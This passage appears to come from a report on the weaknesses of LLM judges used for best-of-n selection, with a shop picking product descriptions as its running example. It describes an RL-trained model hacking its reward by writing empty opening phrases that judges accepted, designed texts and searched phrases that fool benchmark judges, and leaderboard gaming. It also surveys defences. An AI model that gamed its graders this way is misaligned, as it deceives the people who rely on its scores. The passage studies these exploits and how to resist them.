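To check the theory, Halder and Pehlevan had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer mathematics problems and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model grade the answers. As predicted, they found a best number of draws and a best strength of selection. Giving the judge a more detailed prompt made stronger selection worthwhile. They describe the results only as qualitative support, so the shop could not use the formulas to calculate its own *n*.

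### Exploits that people designed

A judge may have faults that ordinary drafts would never expose. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults in three benchmarks that use an LLM judge to grade other models. One of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The researchers submitted a program that answered every instruction with the same uninformative text.

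Texts that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers also designed a text to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. A person would have rejected this text at once, but it won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length. The researchers then improved it by random search, using the judge's responses to other instructions, and it won 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model.

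Raina and colleagues used an automated search to find short phrases that raised the marks of any text they were attached to. They searched against a small model, but some phrases also made larger judges give the highest mark regardless of the text's quality. Pairwise grading was much more resistant to these phrases.

These experiments show that the faults exist, but a shop that samples ordinary descriptions has almost no chance of producing texts that exploit them. Zheng and colleagues used repeated selection in their final stage, but they started from a design that already worked. Raina and colleagues searched specifically for phrases that fool a judge. Both experiments are much more relevant to outside sellers, who could do the same or copy a published exploit.

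### Exploits that appeared through training

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an exploit by accident while training a model with RL to solve problems, with another language model judging its answers against correct ones. The trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had stopped solving the problems and was writing only an empty opening phrase, which the judge kept marking correct.

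The researchers then tried ten near-empty answers, some of them only punctuation, on other judges. Each judge also saw the correct answer. The table shows how often it accepted a near-empty one, on average across five sets of problems and in the worst case:

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
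| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

RL produced the opening phrases, while people added the punctuation. The opening phrases are therefore direct evidence of what optimization can find when nobody is looking for an exploit. The over-formatted answers and invented refusals in the RL runs described earlier are also direct evidence, as is the favoured vocabulary that an optimizer added to a prompt. For a single round of sampling, the most direct evidence comes from ordinary features such as formatting and familiar phrasing, because they are common enough to appear in a small pool.

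### Private variants on a leaderboard

Companies can also use best-of-n on a leaderboard, as in the Chatbot Arena case described earlier. Besides the two identical models, *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them.

Luck alone could account for part of such gains. If 27 variants, the number Meta tested, are equally good and each score has a standard error of about 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. With three variants, it will be about 8 points too high. The researchers also simulated variants that differ in quality, but they describe the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants and about 50 points for twenty. They propose publishing every variant's score and limiting the number of private variants, for example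 to three at a time.

Private testing also gives companies data that they can train on. In one experiment, the researchers increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a related benchmark with an LLM judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

### Correcting for length and style

*Length control* estimates how a model would have scored if its answers had been as long as the reference model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) tested it on one version of GPT-4 with three different prompts:

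| Prompted style | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| Standard | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Verbose | 23.2% | 33.8% |

Asking for longer answers multiplied the win rate by 2.5 before the correction and by 1.6 after it. The gap in percentage points shrank much less, from 13.8 to 12.2. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports a similar partial improvement on Arena-Hard, where correcting for style reduced the correlation between a model's score and its answer length from 0.36 to 0.19.

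These corrections address biases their designers had already identified. The uninformative text from Zheng and colleagues scored higher with length control (86.5%) than without it (76.9%) because it was short.

Changing the judge's instructions also helps in some cases. When Soumik asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, the style bias fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. On pairs where the worse answer was superficially attractive, this raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. Showing the answers in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties made all five judges less accurate on those pairs, with GPT-4o falling from 73% to 62%. All these tests used fixed sets of answers, so they don't show how the improved judges would perform against a new search.

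### Reference answers and pairwise grading

A reference answer gives the judge something definite to check against, but the judge can still make mistakes. Every general-purpose judge in Zhao and colleagues' table had a reference answer. Verga and colleagues tested GPT-4 with reference answers on three sets of simple factual questions. On one set, it agreed with people slightly less than did a program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the text, though it did better than the program on the other two. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was relying too much on its own knowledge. Telling it not to overthink raised its agreement with people from 0.63 to 0.73 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect.

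Hiding the question from the judge can also help. When Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B only the candidate and the reference answer, its acceptance rate for near-empty answers to school mathematics problems fell from 87.6% to zero. On broader reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The shop has no reference answer for a good description, but it could give the judge a list of the product's verified features.

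Pairwise grading improves selection partly because it breaks ties. In Landesberg's experiment with pairs of answers, it reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, though the pairs included 500 easy ones, which inflated recovery. Pairwise grading did worse than single grading in a smaller test that used four candidates per prompt, compared every pair, and also counted the cost.

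The evidence on whether pairwise grading resists exploits is also mixed. Raina and colleagues' phrases had much less effect on pairwise verdicts, even when the search targeted pairwise grading directly. But Zheng and colleagues' uninformative text beat two benchmarks that use pairwise grading.

### Training the judge on known exploits

Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject near-empty answers. They started with 160,000 ordinary graded examples and added 20,000 openings cut from longer solutions, all labelled as wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the average acceptance of near-empty answers changed as follows:

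| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| After ordinary training | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| With the added openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the average improvement came from ordinary training as a judge, but the added examples greatly reduced the worst case. The final judge agreed with people about as well as the one trained without those examples, so it hadn't simply learned to reject more answers.

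None of the ten test answers was in the added training examples, so what the judge learned carried over to similar exploits. But the researchers did not run a new search against the retrained judge. In the earlier experiment with image classifiers, only a new search revealed that retraining had worked for one classifier but not the other. A fair test of this judge would run RL against it and check the highest-scoring answers by hand.

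Measures that required less compute were less reliable. Asking for reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts reduced acceptance from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Panels of different judges

Verga and colleagues built a panel of judges from Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, three smaller models from different companies. The panel's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.917 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 alone, and the panel cost less than a seventh as much. But Haiku and GPT-3.5 each reached 0.883 by themselves, so about two thirds of the gain over GPT-4 came from using judges that were better at this task, and the rest from combining them.

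The panel's errors also varied less across the models it graded. On one set of questions, its deviations from human accuracy ratings had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, against 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. That consistency should reduce the advantage a model gets when a closely related model grades it. In Xu and colleagues' hiring experiment, voting with smaller models and telling the judge to ignore who wrote each résumé reduced self-preference by 17% to 63%. A 63% reduction would still leave about 30 points of an 80-point gap.

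*RoPoLL* (2026) argues that averaging a panel works best when errors are centred on the truth and very large ones are rare, and that LLM judges' errors don't fit this pattern. Like a reward-model ensemble, a panel also can't remove errors that all its members share. Verga and colleagues compared the panel's judgments with people's on ordinary answers and did not search for answers that would fool it.

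### A judge kept out of selection

The shop could also have a second judge grade the published descriptions without any role in choosing them. How much this reveals depends on how closely the two judges' errors match. If their errors have equal variance, a correlation of *r*, and normal distributions independent of quality, then

second judge's overstatement = r × first judge's overstatement

In the earlier example with equal variances of quality and error, the best of 100 drafts had an average score of 3.55 but an average quality of 1.77. A second judge with *r* = 0.5 would give it about 2.66, revealing half the overstatement. A second judge with *r* = 1 would reveal none of it. Likewise, when a generator learned to invent refusals, the larger judge meant to measure true quality also gave them high scores.

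A model from another company may make errors that are more independent of the first judge's, but *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists position and length biases that appear across several model families. The shop's customers are likely to differ more from the first judge than any other language model does. Comparing returns or complaints for selected and randomly chosen descriptions would provide information unavailable to either judge.

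The shop also has to keep the second judge's scores out of later decisions. If it rewrites every description that the second judge scores low and publishes the versions that score high, that judge becomes part of the selection and its scores are inflated too. The shop would then need new human grades to find out whether the descriptions had improved.
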